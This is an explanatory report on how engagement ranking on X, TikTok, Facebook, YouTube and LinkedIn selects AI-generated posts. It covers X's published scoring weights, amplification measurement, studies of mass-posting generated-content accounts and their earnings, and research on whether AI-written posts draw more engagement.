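# Generative AI and engagement-ranked feeds: how ranking selects generated content, and how to govern it

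## How engagement ranking works and how generated content enters a feed

A social media feed is a list of posts that a platform assembles for one user, usually each time they open the app. Early feeds showed posts from the accounts a person followed, newest first. Most large platforms now use a recommender system, which is software that chooses and orders the posts. Most of these systems use engagement ranking, which orders posts by the predicted chance that the user will watch, like, comment, share or click. Feeds also draw on a wider pool of posts than before. On Facebook, Meta mixes "connected content" from friends, groups and followed pages with "recommended content" from people the user may not know.

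In the early 2020s, generative AI models cut the cost of making a post to almost nothing. Generated content is text, images, audio or video made wholly or mostly by such a model. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) describes a one-minute generated video about a poor ginger cat and his unfaithful partner that drew 186.5 million views. Platforms train their ranking software on how users respond to posts, and the people who make posts watch the same responses. This can create a feedback loop between ranking and generation, in which the posts users see change the response data and so change what the platform shows or what producers make next.

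### From a few thousand posts to thirty-five

X, formerly Twitter, is an unusually well documented case. On 13 August 2026 the company published the production code for its default "For You" feed. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (roughly, "copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), reports that earlier releases had mostly contained a demonstration version of the ranking model, while this one included the working weights and the filters. X has kept changing the code since. Peter Mick, an X user who goes through each release with the help of an AI model, interprets the early December 2026 release in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*.

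The process starts by gathering a pool of a few thousand candidate posts from two components. Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows. Phoenix searches the rest of the platform by turning the user's history and each post into learned numerical representations, then retrieving the posts that appear to match best. Phoenix matters a great deal for generated content because it can show strangers posts from an account with no followers, which would reach nobody in a feed limited to followed accounts.

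X then removes duplicates, posts the user has already seen, posts from blocked or muted accounts, and posts containing muted words. Antipov also lists a 48-hour age limit, though the code walk-through *A Like Is Worth 0.5* (2026) reports that the limits vary by candidate source.

Next, Phoenix, a transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots), estimates how likely the user is to take each of many actions on each remaining post, such as liking it, replying, reposting it, copying its link, watching the video, following the author, muting the author, or reporting it. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* puts the number of separate predictions at about sixty. The model scores each candidate against the user's history, independently of the other candidates.

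### The score

To get from many predictions to one order, X multiplies each predicted probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score(user, post) = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + … + wₙ × P(action n)

For example, suppose a platform tracks three actions and weights a like at 1, a comment at 10 and watching to the end at 5.

| | Like (weight 1) | Comment (weight 10) | Watch to the end (weight 5) | Score |
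|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.04 + 0.30 + 3.00 = 3.34 |
| Post B | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.08 + 0.10 + 2.00 = 2.18 |

Post A ranks well above post B, although twice as many people would like B. About nine tenths of A's score comes from people watching to the end. A platform that counted only likes would rank B above A, even with the same posts and audience.

X's real weights follow the same logic but vary more widely. In August, a predicted repost counted for 1 and a predicted reply for 5, or 20 if the reply was to an original post by someone the user follows and who follows them back. The table compares Antipov's August figures with those Mick found in December.

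| Predicted action | August 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Click on the post | 0.4 | 0.274 |
| Follow the author | 4 | 4 |
| Send by direct message | 5 | 5 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 | −234 |

Each weight multiplies the predicted chance that one viewer will like or report the post, not the number of likes or reports it has already received. After the August release, some people claimed that one report cancels 468 likes, because 234 divided by 0.5 is 468. X's developers added a note the next day to correct this. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so its predicted chance would barely affect the score without a very large weight. If a post has a 5% chance of a like and a 0.005% chance of a report,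 the like prediction adds 0.025 to the score and the report prediction subtracts about 0.012.

The weights also change. X changed the weight for "not interested" four times between August and early December. In the 2023 code, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets or 54 likes, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. By August 2026 a reply was worth ten likes. Any measurement of what X's ranking favours therefore applies only to the month in which it was made.

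The weights also don't translate directly into reach. When Twitter multiplied paying subscribers' scores by two to four in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* pointed out that the gain in audience could be smaller than twofold or larger than fourfold, depending on the user and the tweet, and that only Twitter could measure it. X's later move to a ranker based on Grok, the AI model behind its chatbot, has made the code even less informative to read. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann, a computational social scientist, noted that earlier versions had openly revealed preferences for Elon Musk's posts, and judged the newer code less transparent than it first appears. A trained transformer could encode such a preference in its parameters, and reading the source code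 would not reveal it. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, said that outsiders can run the ranker themselves, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, but they run it on synthetic data, without the users.

Every weight in the list applies to something a viewer might do, and none depends on how the post was made. Li and Banks report that Jagjit Chawla, Facebook's vice president of product, said Facebook also treats AI slop like any human-made post and lets the ranking respond to users' signals. So if ranking favours generated posts, it does so because the model predicts more engagement for them, or because there are so many of them.

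### Adjustments, filters and the trial audience

X adjusts the scores before it builds the feed. It multiplies the score of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75. It also reduces the scores of additional posts by the same author, so that the second keeps 62.5% of its score, the third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. It then reorders the top of the list to separate similar posts. The author penalty limits an account that posts forty times a day, but it does much less about forty accounts that each post once, which a generator makes easy to fill. According to Mick, X has written code that would show only the best-scoring copy when several accounts post the same image, but has left it switched off.

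X selects 50 of the ranked posts and shows 35. The other 15 replace any posts dropped in a final set of checks, which can also put a post behind a warning. If the reader follows the author, X skips 26 of these checks, including a spam classifier tuned to catch as much spam as possible even if it raises more false alarms. A post can therefore stay visible to an account's followers while new readers never see it. Mick also mentions an automatic 30-day label named "llm slop" (LLM stands for large language model), one of the few places where the published system considers whether a machine wrote something. X applies it to replies under other people's posts, not to the posts that fill the feed.

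Nobody has responded to a new post yet, so the ranking model has little information about it. Platforms therefore give new posts exploration traffic, a small audience used to learn how users respond. In the August code, X could lift one post per feed to around 15th or 16th place if the post was less than a day old, had fewer than 1,000 views and came from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers. By December, on Mick's reading, the follower limit had risen to 50,000, the trial ended after two hours or 200 views, and early likes determined which new posts got a trial. The August code also contains an unused option to pick trial posts with a multi-armed bandit, a method that spreads trials across uncertain options and shifts towards those that do well.

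X built this trial slot to help small authors, but it also gives anyone with a generator a free way to test what works. If, for illustration, one trial in a hundred leads to wide distribution, someone who makes a single post has a 1% chance of it. Someone who generates a hundred different posts has a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of at least one success, provided the trials are independent and each post gets one. Automated AI accounts, which use generative tools to mass-produce posts and test what spreads, exploit this. Each feed has only one trial slot, so a generated post that fills it takes a trial away from a new human author.

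### Measuring what ranking adds

If a generated video draws millions of views, that alone does not tell us whether ranking helped it. Perhaps it would have done as well in any feed. Researchers therefore speak of amplification, the extra exposure a kind of content gets from ranking compared with a stated baseline. The baseline is the feed used for comparison, such as a chronological feed or a random draw from the eligible posts. The amplification ratio puts a number on it:

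amplification ratio = share of exposure under ranking ÷ share of exposure under the baseline

A ratio of 1 means ranking leaves the share unchanged. Prevalence is a separate measure: the share of posts or views that a kind of content makes up.

Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, used data from US Twitter users in February 2023, for whom an earlier team had recorded the chronological feed and the engagement-ranked feed at the same moment. In a politically balanced group of 376 users, they counted a link whenever a feed showed a user at least one post from an account. Elon Musk's account had 94 of about 31,900 links in the chronological feeds (0.29%) and 179 of about 17,700 in the ranked ones (1.01%), an amplification ratio of 3.4.

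Ranking reduced the number of users who saw the US president's account from 74 to 68 but raised the account's share of links from 0.23% to 0.38%, a ratio of about 1.7. The ranked feeds drew on roughly half as many accounts, so each remaining account took a larger share of a smaller total. An amplification ratio is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the study counted.

The choice of baseline can matter even more, particularly for generated content from accounts that few people follow. Suppose such content makes up 10% of a ranked feed, 2% of a chronological feed of followed accounts and 20% of all eligible posts. Its share of the ranked feed is 5 times its share of the chronological feed, so ranking seems to amplify it strongly. But that share is only half of what a random draw from eligible posts would give, so ranking seems to reduce it. The chronological baseline suits measuring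 what changed for users when platforms left the follow-only feed, while the random baseline suits testing whether the ranker selects generated posts at a higher rate than the other posts available to it.

In a sock-puppet audit, researchers run controlled accounts and record what the platform recommends to them. This keeps the complicated histories of real users out of the data. But critics object, as Efstratiou and colleagues note, that recommendations partly reflect preferences the system has learned from users, so researchers cannot attribute the result to the algorithm unless the audit controls for user behaviour.

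### Three ways of joining generation to ranking

In the simplest arrangement, outsiders make content with any generative tool and post it to a platform, which ranks it along with everything else. They learn what works from view counts and payments. Li and Banks point to TikTok's Creator Rewards Program, which as of August 2026 required at least 100,000 views in the previous 30 days and so pays for virality, regardless of what produced it. This feedback affects what producers generate, but slowly, because people have to read the numbers and adjust their prompts.

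One company can also run both the generator and the feed. Google has put its video model Veo 3 into YouTube Shorts, and Meta's Vibes and OpenAI's now-closed Sora app were built around generated video. Such a company decides both what the tool makes easy to produce and what the feed rewards, and it holds the data from both.

Ranking and generation are most tightly connected in a closed loop, in which engagement signals from the feed directly train or steer the generator. A typical design would train a reward model to predict a score such as click-through rate, then train the generator to produce posts that the model scores higher. No one would need to review which posts did well. A company that owns both the feed and the generator has what it needs to build such a system, but owning both is not evidence that it has built one.

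### What counts as slop

Much of the public argument about generated content in feeds uses the term "AI slop", which has no agreed definition. It often means low-effort, mass-produced generated content. Cambridge Dictionary, which added the sense in June 2025, defines slop as online content of very low quality, especially when AI has made it. That definition also covers content made by people, but it excludes a well-made AI film.

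Li and Banks instead collected 516 Reddit posts and comments containing the phrase, written in six forums between January 2023 and October 2025, and sorted them by theme. Most complaints concerned visible faults such as merged bodies and plots that make no sense. But 35 items rejected content simply because a machine had made it, including one AI image whose message the commenters approved of. Another 68 expressed enjoyment, and some posters defended what they liked by saying it was not slop. From this, Li and Banks define slop as AI-generated content whose worth audiences dispute, which has "constitutional defects" (faults in the content itself or in how it came about) and which "platform logics" (such as payment for views) make possible.

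This definition of slop fairly describes how people use the word, but it is awkward for measurement because whether a video counts depends partly on whether viewers object to it, which a researcher coding a thousand videos cannot easily observe. Most counts of slop therefore rely on something visible, such as obvious signs of AI or a high posting rate, and two studies that use different criteria can report very different prevalence for the same feed.

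### Four risks to test

Combining generated content with engagement ranking raises four main worries: deception, the spread of harmful material, the crowding out of human work, and content steered towards compulsive use. All four appear in Li and Banks's material. Because they gathered it by searching for a pejorative term, partly in forums devoted to the subject, it can show that people have these complaints but not how common the harms are.

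Deception means that viewers mistake generated content for a record of something real. Posters described invented celebrity deaths and staged political endorsements, and one said their parents gave up prescribed treatment after watching AI-generated ads. Ranking adds to the damage only if false posts have higher predicted engagement than true ones, or if it shows false posts to people who are worse at spotting them.

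The harmful material in the Reddit posts was often cartoon cruelty, such as kittens in blenders and animal characters in scenes suggestive of rape. Large negative weights on reports and mutes should push such posts down, but only if the model predicts that viewers will object. A video that fascinates more people than it repels can still rank high.

Generated posts can crowd out others because a feed has a fixed size. If ten of the 35 posts in a feed are generated, ten other posts are left out, and their makers lose the attention and income those posts would have brought. This could happen through volume alone, even if ranking favored neither human nor generated posts, so assessing crowding out requires evidence on prevalence as well as amplification.

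Compulsive use is the hardest of the four to establish. Engagement ranking already promotes whatever keeps people watching, so a ranking model scores a poster who "ironically never skipped" an AI slop video the same way as a satisfied viewer. Generative AI makes it possible to produce posts that fit this engagement signal in any quantity. To show harm, a study would have to find that people watch more than they want to, and watch-time logs cannot distinguish that from enjoyment.

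## Mass posting by automated accounts

Making a video used to take so much work that few people could put many of them in front of a trial audience. In *After One-Click Video*, Zou and Xu (2026) report that their production team once needed five days to make a five-minute science video from motion graphics. In autumn 2026, with a language model writing the program that draws each frame, the team finished three to five videos a day and still checked each one. They estimate that without the checks it could make twenty a day, or a hundred in the five days one used to take. At that rate, a producer gets as many hits as one who spends five days on a careful video, even if each quick video is only a hundredth as likely to become a hit.

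Zou and Xu argue that production costs used to give platforms a free first round of selection by keeping most people out. People tried to get around those costs long before generative AI. Demand Media, a content farm of the late 2000s, paid freelancers $15 to $20 per piece and published more than 4,000 articles and videos a day. By 2024, image generators had made the freelancers unnecessary. Michigan Public (2024) covered a study by Georgetown and Stanford researchers of more than 100 Facebook pages that routinely posted AI images, with some pages posting them dozens of times a day.

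### Why more posts mean more hits

Posting many videos raises the chance of a hit, because a small share of posts gets most of the views. For *Just Another Hour on TikTok* (2025), Steel, Ruths and colleagues collected nearly every post still available from one hour of 10 April 2024. The average post had 2,533 views, but the most common count was about 100. Among the 80,682 TikTok videos covered in *#TulsaFlop* (2020), the top 1% received 76% of all plays. *Shorter Is Different* (2024) found that on the Chinese platform Kuaishou, the top 0.1% of videos received 58.8% of views and the bottom 80% received 1.6%.

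The odds build up over a month of posting just as they do with X's trial slot. If each post independently has a 0.1% chance of becoming a hit, a figure chosen for illustration, the results are:

| Posts in a month | Chance of at least one hit | Average number of hits |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.2% | 0.01 |
| 341 (11 a day for 31 days) | 29% | 0.34 |
| 3,410 (ten accounts at that rate) | 97% | 3.4 |

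Individual posts are no better in one row than in the next, and almost all of them fail in every row. Real posts also break the assumptions. Fifty versions of one bad idea will probably fail together, so they give a producer fewer than fifty independent chances. But a producer who learns from each round can raise the odds for later posts.

Buffer's *How Often Should You Post on TikTok in 2026* (2025) offers a rough test using 11.4 million posts from more than 150,000 accounts, though Buffer sells a tool for scheduling posts and has an interest in the answer. Median views hardly changed with frequency, at 489 for accounts that posted once a week and 459 for those that posted eleven times or more. The 90th percentile, which the top tenth of posts exceed, rose from 3,722 views to 14,401.

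Buffer's explanation is that posting more gives more chances to get lucky, but it measured the 90th percentile of views per post, which luck alone should not raise. Perhaps accounts that post often are better or larger, or people post more while things are going well, or TikTok favors active accounts. When Buffer compared each account with itself over time, posting at the highest frequency brought up to 34% more views per post. A mass poster would benefit even without this gain, as long as extra posts didn't reduce the reach of the others. But Buffer's top band starts at eleven posts a week, so its results don't show what happens at eleven a day.

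Steel and colleagues also found that posts published in the first second of a minute, a likely sign of scheduling software, averaged 3,899 views, compared with 2,502 for other posts. Professional teams schedule their posts too, so this doesn't show that automation caused the difference.

### What mass posting does to the trial audience

A platform that tries out every new post gives producers a reason to submit more of them. Shin, Lee and Ok (2021), in *Multi-armed Bandit Algorithm against Strategic Replication*, proved this for UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm. At each step UCB1 shows the item with the highest index:

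index = average reward so far + √(2 ln t ÷ n)

Here t is the number of steps so far and n is the number of times the algorithm has shown that item. The second term is large for items that few people have seen, so every new item gets some turns. UCB1 does not account for who submitted each item, so a producer who registers extra copies of the same item gets extra turns. Shin and colleagues show that adding more copies always benefits the producer.

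Their remedy is to choose a producer first, based on the combined record of all their items, and then choose one item from that producer. Each producer gets roughly the same amount of exploration however many items they submit, so they no longer benefit from submitting copies. But the platform has to know which items belong to the same producer, so someone with many accounts can get around this remedy, much as they can get around X's author penalty. The proof also concerns exact copies. Producers are probably more tempted to submit generated variations, since one of them may turn out better than the original.

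Trials use up viewers' time, which does not grow with the number of posts. Zou and Xu built a toy model in which a post must pass trials with audiences of 100, 500 and 2,500 people, good posts start at 5% of new posts, and the total number of trial views stays fixed. When mediocre posts triple the number of new posts, the top pool still holds almost only good posts. Good posts fall to about 12% of the top pool at ten times the original volume and about 0.1% at a hundred times. The numbers are illustrative, and the model assumes that AI adds no good posts. If good posts multiply at the same rate as the rest, they still make up only about 10% of the top pool at a hundred times the original volume.

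TikTok's figures suggest how far off that point is. If every post in April 2024 had received a first audience of 100, these trials would have used about 4% of all views. With ten times as many posts and the same total viewing, they would use about 40%. Generated video has not yet come close to increasing uploads tenfold. *Measured from the feed* (2026) adds up the counts that video-generation companies publish and estimates about 6.2 billion videos a year, many of which their makers never post. Steel and colleagues estimated 269 million TikTok posts in one day, or about 98 billion a year. The 6.2 billion excludes generated stills and code-drawn videos like Zou and Xu's, so the total supply of generated content is larger, but it is a fraction of what people already upload.

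### The TikTok accounts

The most detailed evidence here on how automated AI accounts behave comes from *Prompt, Upload, Repeat* (2025), a study by AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates platforms' algorithms. AI Forensics calls them "Agentic AI Accounts", a name it coined after an earlier study of hashtag searches. For *Prompt, Upload, Repeat*, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) opened a TikTok account in Italy and watched a few dozen generated posts so that TikTok would recommend more. Then, on three days in July and August 2025, they scrolled the For You feed for two hours, watching posts that looked generated to the end and skipping the others within five seconds. From the watch history they identified 383 accounts that posted generated content. They were able to track 354 of these, visiting each profile daily from 13 August to 13 September.

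Most of the accounts were new, with 65.1% opened in 2025. 78.5% appeared to have posted only generated content since they were opened. During the month, 205 accounts posted, 123 posted nothing, and 26 ended with fewer posts than they had started with. The most active account posted 374 times, about twelve times a day, and one account posted 70 times in a single day. Even in this sample, only 61 accounts averaged more than one post a day.

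The study's best-known totals are 43,798 posts and more than 4.5 billion views. According to its executive summary, the accounts published all those posts during the month of monitoring. According to the results section, 43,798 is the total the accounts had uploaded, and 9,898 of those posts came from that month. The results section must be right, because the 205 active accounts, only 11 of which posted more than a hundred times, cannot have produced 43,798 posts in a month.

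The 4.5 billion views look like a lifetime total as well. The ten most-viewed accounts drew about 346 million views in the month. For all 4.5 billion to fall in that month, the other 344 accounts would have needed an average of about 12 million each, yet more than a third of all the accounts posted nothing new. But the OECD's *AI-Generated Harmful Content Spreads Widely on TikTok* (2025), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, places all the views in one month. If both totals cover the accounts' whole history, the average is about 103,000 views per post. Dividing the views by the month's 9,898 posts would then give a meaningless 455,000, because the two figures cover different periods.

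Even 103,000 is a poor guide to what someone can expect from posting generated videos. It is forty times the average that Steel and colleagues found for TikTok as a whole, but AI Forensics found its accounts through a feed that was already recommending them. Accounts whose posts never got past the trial audience had almost no chance of entering the sample, so the study undercounts failures by an unknown amount. Estimating that amount would require a random sample of generated posts, including those that nobody watched.

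Accounts in the sample that posted more tended to get only slightly more views (a correlation of 0.20). None of the ten accounts that posted most was among the ten with the most views. The ten busiest accounts averaged between 774 and 70,474 views per post, and one account that posted 187 times averaged 1,289. This is consistent with a few hits outweighing all other posts, but it also means that a producer's choice of format matters much more than the bare sum suggests.

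### What they posted and how they chose it

Almost a third of the accounts posted sexualised images of women, some with childlike features. The researchers' viewing had steered their feed towards this material, so the share is a poor estimate for TikTok in general. None of the ten most-viewed accounts specialised in such images, so posting them does not seem to have been the surest way to attract viewers. Those ten accounts mostly posted cute or sensational videos, such as toddlers, animals and clickbait stories.

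The most active account posted fake news footage. Another fake news account put logos such as that of ABC News on invented events. It had more than 85 million views across 1,333 videos by mid-September and disappeared from TikTok a month later. Other accounts posted staged interviews in which "immigrants" confirmed stereotypes about themselves. Eight accounts joined a trend that began as satire about Israel and turned into antisemitic caricature, and one of them drew almost 1.5 million views with 23 posts. A few accounts gave health advice. Of the generated posts, 55% had not been labeled as AI-generated by either the account or TikTok.

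About two thirds of the accounts stuck to one theme and posted slight variations on it, often from what looked like the same prompt. Another 19% switched themes as trends changed. When a format became popular, new accounts emerged that copied it. For example, 22 specialised in scenes of young women crowded by men on a metro train, in some cases amounting to sexual assault. Websites sell this copying as a service. Yapper.so, which one of the accounts advertised, offers ready-made prompts alongside example videos, some with their view counts, so newcomers can start from a format that has already worked.

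Producers describe the same method. The ADM+S Centre's *Behind "AI slop"* (2026) summarises fieldwork in China between 2023 and 2025 in which researchers interviewed and observed people who make such videos. A typical creator could make more than 50 videos a week. Creators studied viral videos to work out a formula, tested it before producing in bulk, dropped it if it failed, and ran several accounts at once. One creator whom Tang and Wikström met during earlier research described this as earning from the "productivity gap" between himself and people without AI.

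### Facebook and YouTube in 2026

Studies of other platforms have found similar, larger operations. In *Facebook's News Slop Economy*, Lavigne, Desblancs-Patel and colleagues (2026) traced 340 Facebook pages, run largely from Vietnam, that post invented stories about politics, celebrities and sport to readers in Canada, the US, the UK and Europe. The pages had published 355,296 posts since the start of 2025, with a peak of 3,919 on 4 May 2026. On that day they averaged between eleven and twelve posts each, close to the pace of the busiest TikTok account.

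The posts drew more than 95 million reactions, comments and shares, or about 270 each. The operators reused one story template for different public figures, including politicians from opposing parties, which suggests they cared about clicks rather than who won. Of 5,894 posts on the network's Canadian-news pages, 54% were false or unsupported.

DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes 26 YouTube channels that mixed real news with invented events, such as the destruction of a Ukrainian port. Synthetic voices read most of the scripts, and the producers of at least one channel left a chatbot's editing suggestions in the video descriptions. Several channels covered Armenia and Azerbaijan in the summer of 2025, then switched to Ukraine at about the same time, and some later moved on to unrest in Iran. DFRLab interprets this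 as a sign that someone was testing which conflicts drew viewers, though channels that simply followed the news would have made some of the same shifts.

Both teams followed links between accounts, such as shared stories and synchronised posting, so their samples include failures that a feed would have hidden. The smallest YouTube channel had thirteen subscribers, and some videos had fewer than ten views. The network's 26 channels had more than 1.8 billion lifetime views in total, but one channel accounted for over a billion of them, so the operator did not need the others to do well.

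### Who makes money

TikTok's Creator Rewards Program requires 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in 30 days, and it pays only for videos that last at least a minute and reach 1,000 views. Of the accounts AI Forensics monitored, 129 had enough followers, 89 of these also had enough views, and 62 of those had made at least one video longer than a minute. Only 13% of the accounts' videos qualified. Many videos were too short because video generators make short clips, and most posts ran for five to eight seconds. Some creators stitched clips together to reach a minute. One told the same 35-second story twice in different versions, probably because the generator had returned both.

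Some accounts sought other income. Stanusch and colleagues found 12 that posted advertisements or sponsored content (printed as "125" in their text because a footnote number follows the 12). Two of the 12 sold health supplements, and both lost most of their audience after they switched to selling. Thirty-eight accounts used their profiles to promote AI tools, websites or paid courses on making viral videos. Sellers of courses or generation credits get paid whether or not the buyer's videos attract viewers.

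Producers can keep posting despite poor odds because each video costs so little to make. Stanusch and colleagues estimated that 10,289 of the videos would cost $8,100 to $25,800 in total at the rates of commercial generators, or roughly $0.80 to $2.50 each. With a 0.1% chance of a hit, each hit would cost $800 to $2,500 on average, not counting discarded clips and the producer's time.

Whether a hit repays that depends on the platform. In 2024 404 Media quoted a promoter of AI images who claimed that Facebook paid $100 for 1,000 likes, but he had an interest in making it sound profitable. EMARKETER's *Meta monetization checks keep flowing to pages that break its rules* reports, citing the Australian broadcaster ABC, that Facebook paid nearly $3 billion to about 16.2 million accounts in 2025, an average of around $185 each. Earnings are surely as uneven as reach, so most accounts will have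 received less. Some of the Chinese creators in the ADM+S Centre's study reported earning between AU$2,700 and AU$7,000 a month, though people who had given up would have been harder to find and interview.

According to Search Engine Journal, the video-editing company Kapwing examined 15,000 trending YouTube channels and found 278 that posted only AI slop. As of October 2025, those channels together earned an estimated $117 million a year in advertising revenue. That averages about $420,000 per channel, but Kapwing looked only at trending channels, which leaves out nearly all the failures.

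One of the most successful channels, South Korea's Three Minutes Wisdom, had about 2 billion views from only 140 videos, PPC Land reports. Its videos show cute pets defeating wild animals. Kapwing estimated its advertising income at about $4 million a year, and the channel also carried what looked like an affiliate link to an online shop.

Other operators don't need the platform to pay them. The Vietnamese-run pages earned their money from advertising on the websites they linked to. Google's automated systems placed much of this advertising, so Canadian companies and public bodies paid for some of it without knowing. In July 2026, 404 Media reported on Rosabella, a supplement company that used AI-made TikTok videos to sell its own products, some of which US regulators had recalled. Because the videos are cheap advertising, a seller like this can profit from far fewer views than a producer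 would need to live on TikTok's payments.

Losing an account is the main remaining risk, and it is greatest for accounts that have built a following. In January 2026, YouTube terminated 16 mass-production channels that together had 4.7 billion lifetime views, according to The Next Web's *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*. A small operator loses little. AI Forensics saw one TikTok account that posted generated explosions and disasters disappear and then return under a new name. As some channels in the network DFRLab studied went offline, new ones with the same features replaced them.

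## Whether generated posts earn more engagement

X and Facebook rank generated posts by the same signals as human ones, so a generated post gains an advantage only if people engage with it more, or if the ranking model predicts that they will. Mass posting can succeed even without higher engagement per post, because a producer needs only a few hits. But if generated posts do earn more engagement, they will spread further than human posts given the same initial exposure.

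### A million LinkedIn posts

In *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) tested whether generated posts earn more engagement on LinkedIn. They collected 995,629 public posts of at least 50 words, published by 420,288 people between June 2025 and February 2026. They scored each post from 0 to 1 with EditLens, a model that estimates how heavily AI wrote or edited a text.

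The score is rough. LinkedIn posts from before ChatGPT averaged 0.390, and EditLens classed 6.6% of them as "AI-generated", its top class, although almost none of them could have been. Posts from 2025 and 2026 averaged 0.504, with 23.2% in the top class. A difference of 0.1 on this scale is therefore nearly as large as the whole rise in LinkedIn's average since ChatGPT.

Wu and colleagues compared each post with other posts by the same author, to avoid confusing AI use with other differences between authors. The fifth of authors with the highest AI scores asked readers for comments in 3.4% of their posts, against 1.0% in the lowest fifth, and wrote less about politics. The researchers could make this comparison for 559,149 posts by 106,968 people, and they held the month and the day of the week constant.

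A post that scored 0.1 higher than the author's other posts received 1.5% more engagement (reactions plus comments). Reactions were 1.5% higher and comments 1.9% higher. The median post had 66 reactions and 5 comments, so the gain for a typical post is about one extra response. A post that scored 1 would receive about 16% more engagement than a post by the same author that scored 0, though few authors' posts vary that much.

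### Where the extra engagement comes from

AI-assisted posts were longer and contained fewer links. To find out how much of the 1.5% came from differences like these, Wu and colleagues used a mediation analysis, which splits an association into parts that run through other measured variables. It takes three regressions:

1. The first measures the total association between the AI score and engagement, c.
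2. The second measures how much each feature k, such as length, changes as the AI score rises, aₖ.
3. The third measures how much engagement changes with each feature when the AI score and the other features stay fixed, bₖ. It also gives what remains of the AI score's own association, c′.

The parts then add up:

c = c′ + a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ

Take length. As the AI score goes from 0 to 1, the logarithm of the word count rises by 0.291, which makes the post about a third longer. Each unit of that logarithm goes with a rise of 0.31 in the logarithm of engagement. Multiplying the two gives about 0.09 of a total of 0.152. The ten features Wu and colleagues measured divide the total as follows:

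| Part of the association | Size (log engagement) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Post length | +0.091 | 59.9% |
| Fewer links | +0.052 | 34.0% |
| Requests for engagement, including closing questions | +0.007 | 4.8% |
| Hashtags, emoji and bulleted lines | −0.005 | −3.2% |
| Sentiment | −0.005 | −3.1% |
| Remainder (c′) | +0.012 | 7.6% |

The features account for 92.4% of the association, and the remainder is too small to distinguish from zero. For comments, they account for only 72.4% of the gain. Engagement bait, meaning explicit appeals to comment, share or follow, explains only about 2.5% of the extra engagement. Posts with such appeals get many more comments, but an author's AI-assisted posts contain only slightly more such appeals. The rest of the third row comes from closing questions, which AI-assisted posts used less often and which were associated with lower engagement.

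On LinkedIn, a person who wrote longer posts and left out links could apparently have got nearly the same engagement without AI. The advantage is still relevant to a feed, because a ranking model responds to the post as it stands and AI makes long posts quick to write.

The data would look the same whether AI makes posts longer and the length then attracts readers, as the word "mediation" suggests, or people first decide to write a long post and then use AI for it. For example, someone may type one paragraph above a link to a news story but use a chatbot to write a long essay on leadership. Wu and colleagues also point out that people may use AI more on the posts they most want to do well. In both cases, the AI score would rise with engagement even though using AI caused none of it.

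A more important gap for the question of ranking is that Wu and colleagues had no data on impressions, the number of times LinkedIn displayed each post. The number of responses depends on both how many people see a post and what share of them respond. Suppose 1,000 people see a post and 71 respond. One more response could mean that LinkedIn showed the post to about 14 more people, who responded at the same rate, or that the same 1,000 people liked it slightly better. Ranking would explain the first case and readers' taste the second, but the response count is the same in both. The result for links is ambiguous in the same way, since readers who click a link may leave before they react, or LinkedIn may show posts with links to fewer people.

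### What happened when authors used more AI

Wu and colleagues also compared the first and second halves of 44,936 authors' posting histories. Authors whose average AI score rose by at least 0.1 gained 5.6% in engagement per post and posted 10.7% more often. Authors whose score barely changed gained 1.9% and posted 5.7% less often.

Two details weaken the evidence that adopting AI increases both posting and engagement. Authors whose score fell by at least 0.1 also posted 4.5% more, so much of the difference in posting accompanies a change in the score in either direction. The engagement result is more consistent, since those authors lost 6.4% of their engagement per post. But the gain for authors whose score rose, relative to those whose score barely changed, shrank from 3.7% to a statistically insignificant 0.9% when Wu and colleagues included everyone with at least two posts.

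The second is that the groups may contain few people who adopted or gave up AI. One group's average rose from 0.412 to 0.579, and the other's fell from 0.580 to 0.414. The median author had only seven posts, so ordinary variation between posts could produce much of this nearly symmetrical change.

### Misleading posts on X

X provides impression counts, so researchers can compare a post's views with the responses it receives. In *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025) examined 82,076 misleading posts that had received a helpful Community Note between January 2023 and January 2025. Community Notes are corrections written by X's users, and X shows one to everybody only after raters with different perspectives have found it helpful. The researchers used a language model to identify, from the notes, 6,024 posts (7.3%) as containing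 AI-generated material.

The table shows how much more of each type of response these posts received than other misleading posts. The second column adjusts for topic, tone, type of media, the author's followers and other features.

| | Simple average | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions | +40.2% | +12.3% |
| Reposts | +16.9% | +15.9% |
| Likes | +47.8% | +19.3% |

Much of the raw difference in views and likes therefore reflects what the posts showed and who posted them. Dividing the adjusted figures for likes and reposts by the one for views gives roughly 6% more likes and 3% more reposts per view. These smaller differences are closer to what X's ranking model would pick up. They still can't show what ranking did, because reposts bring in new viewers, who can then repost.

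*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) is the newest and largest study of the kinds of engagement involved. They searched Community Notes from January 2021 to January 2026 for notes that mentioned images or videos, and found 66,135 pairs of a note and an image post and 86,131 pairs of a note and a video post. They used keywords and a vision-language model to sort the pairs into AI-generated media, edited media and "miscaptioned" media, meaning real images or footage in a false context. Miscaptioned items were the most common, at 60.2% of the image pairs and 75.6% of the video pairs, while AI-generated items made up 16.3% and 12.8%. In a manual check of 600 pairs, the labels for AI-generated items agreed with human judgement for 91% of images and 87% of videos.

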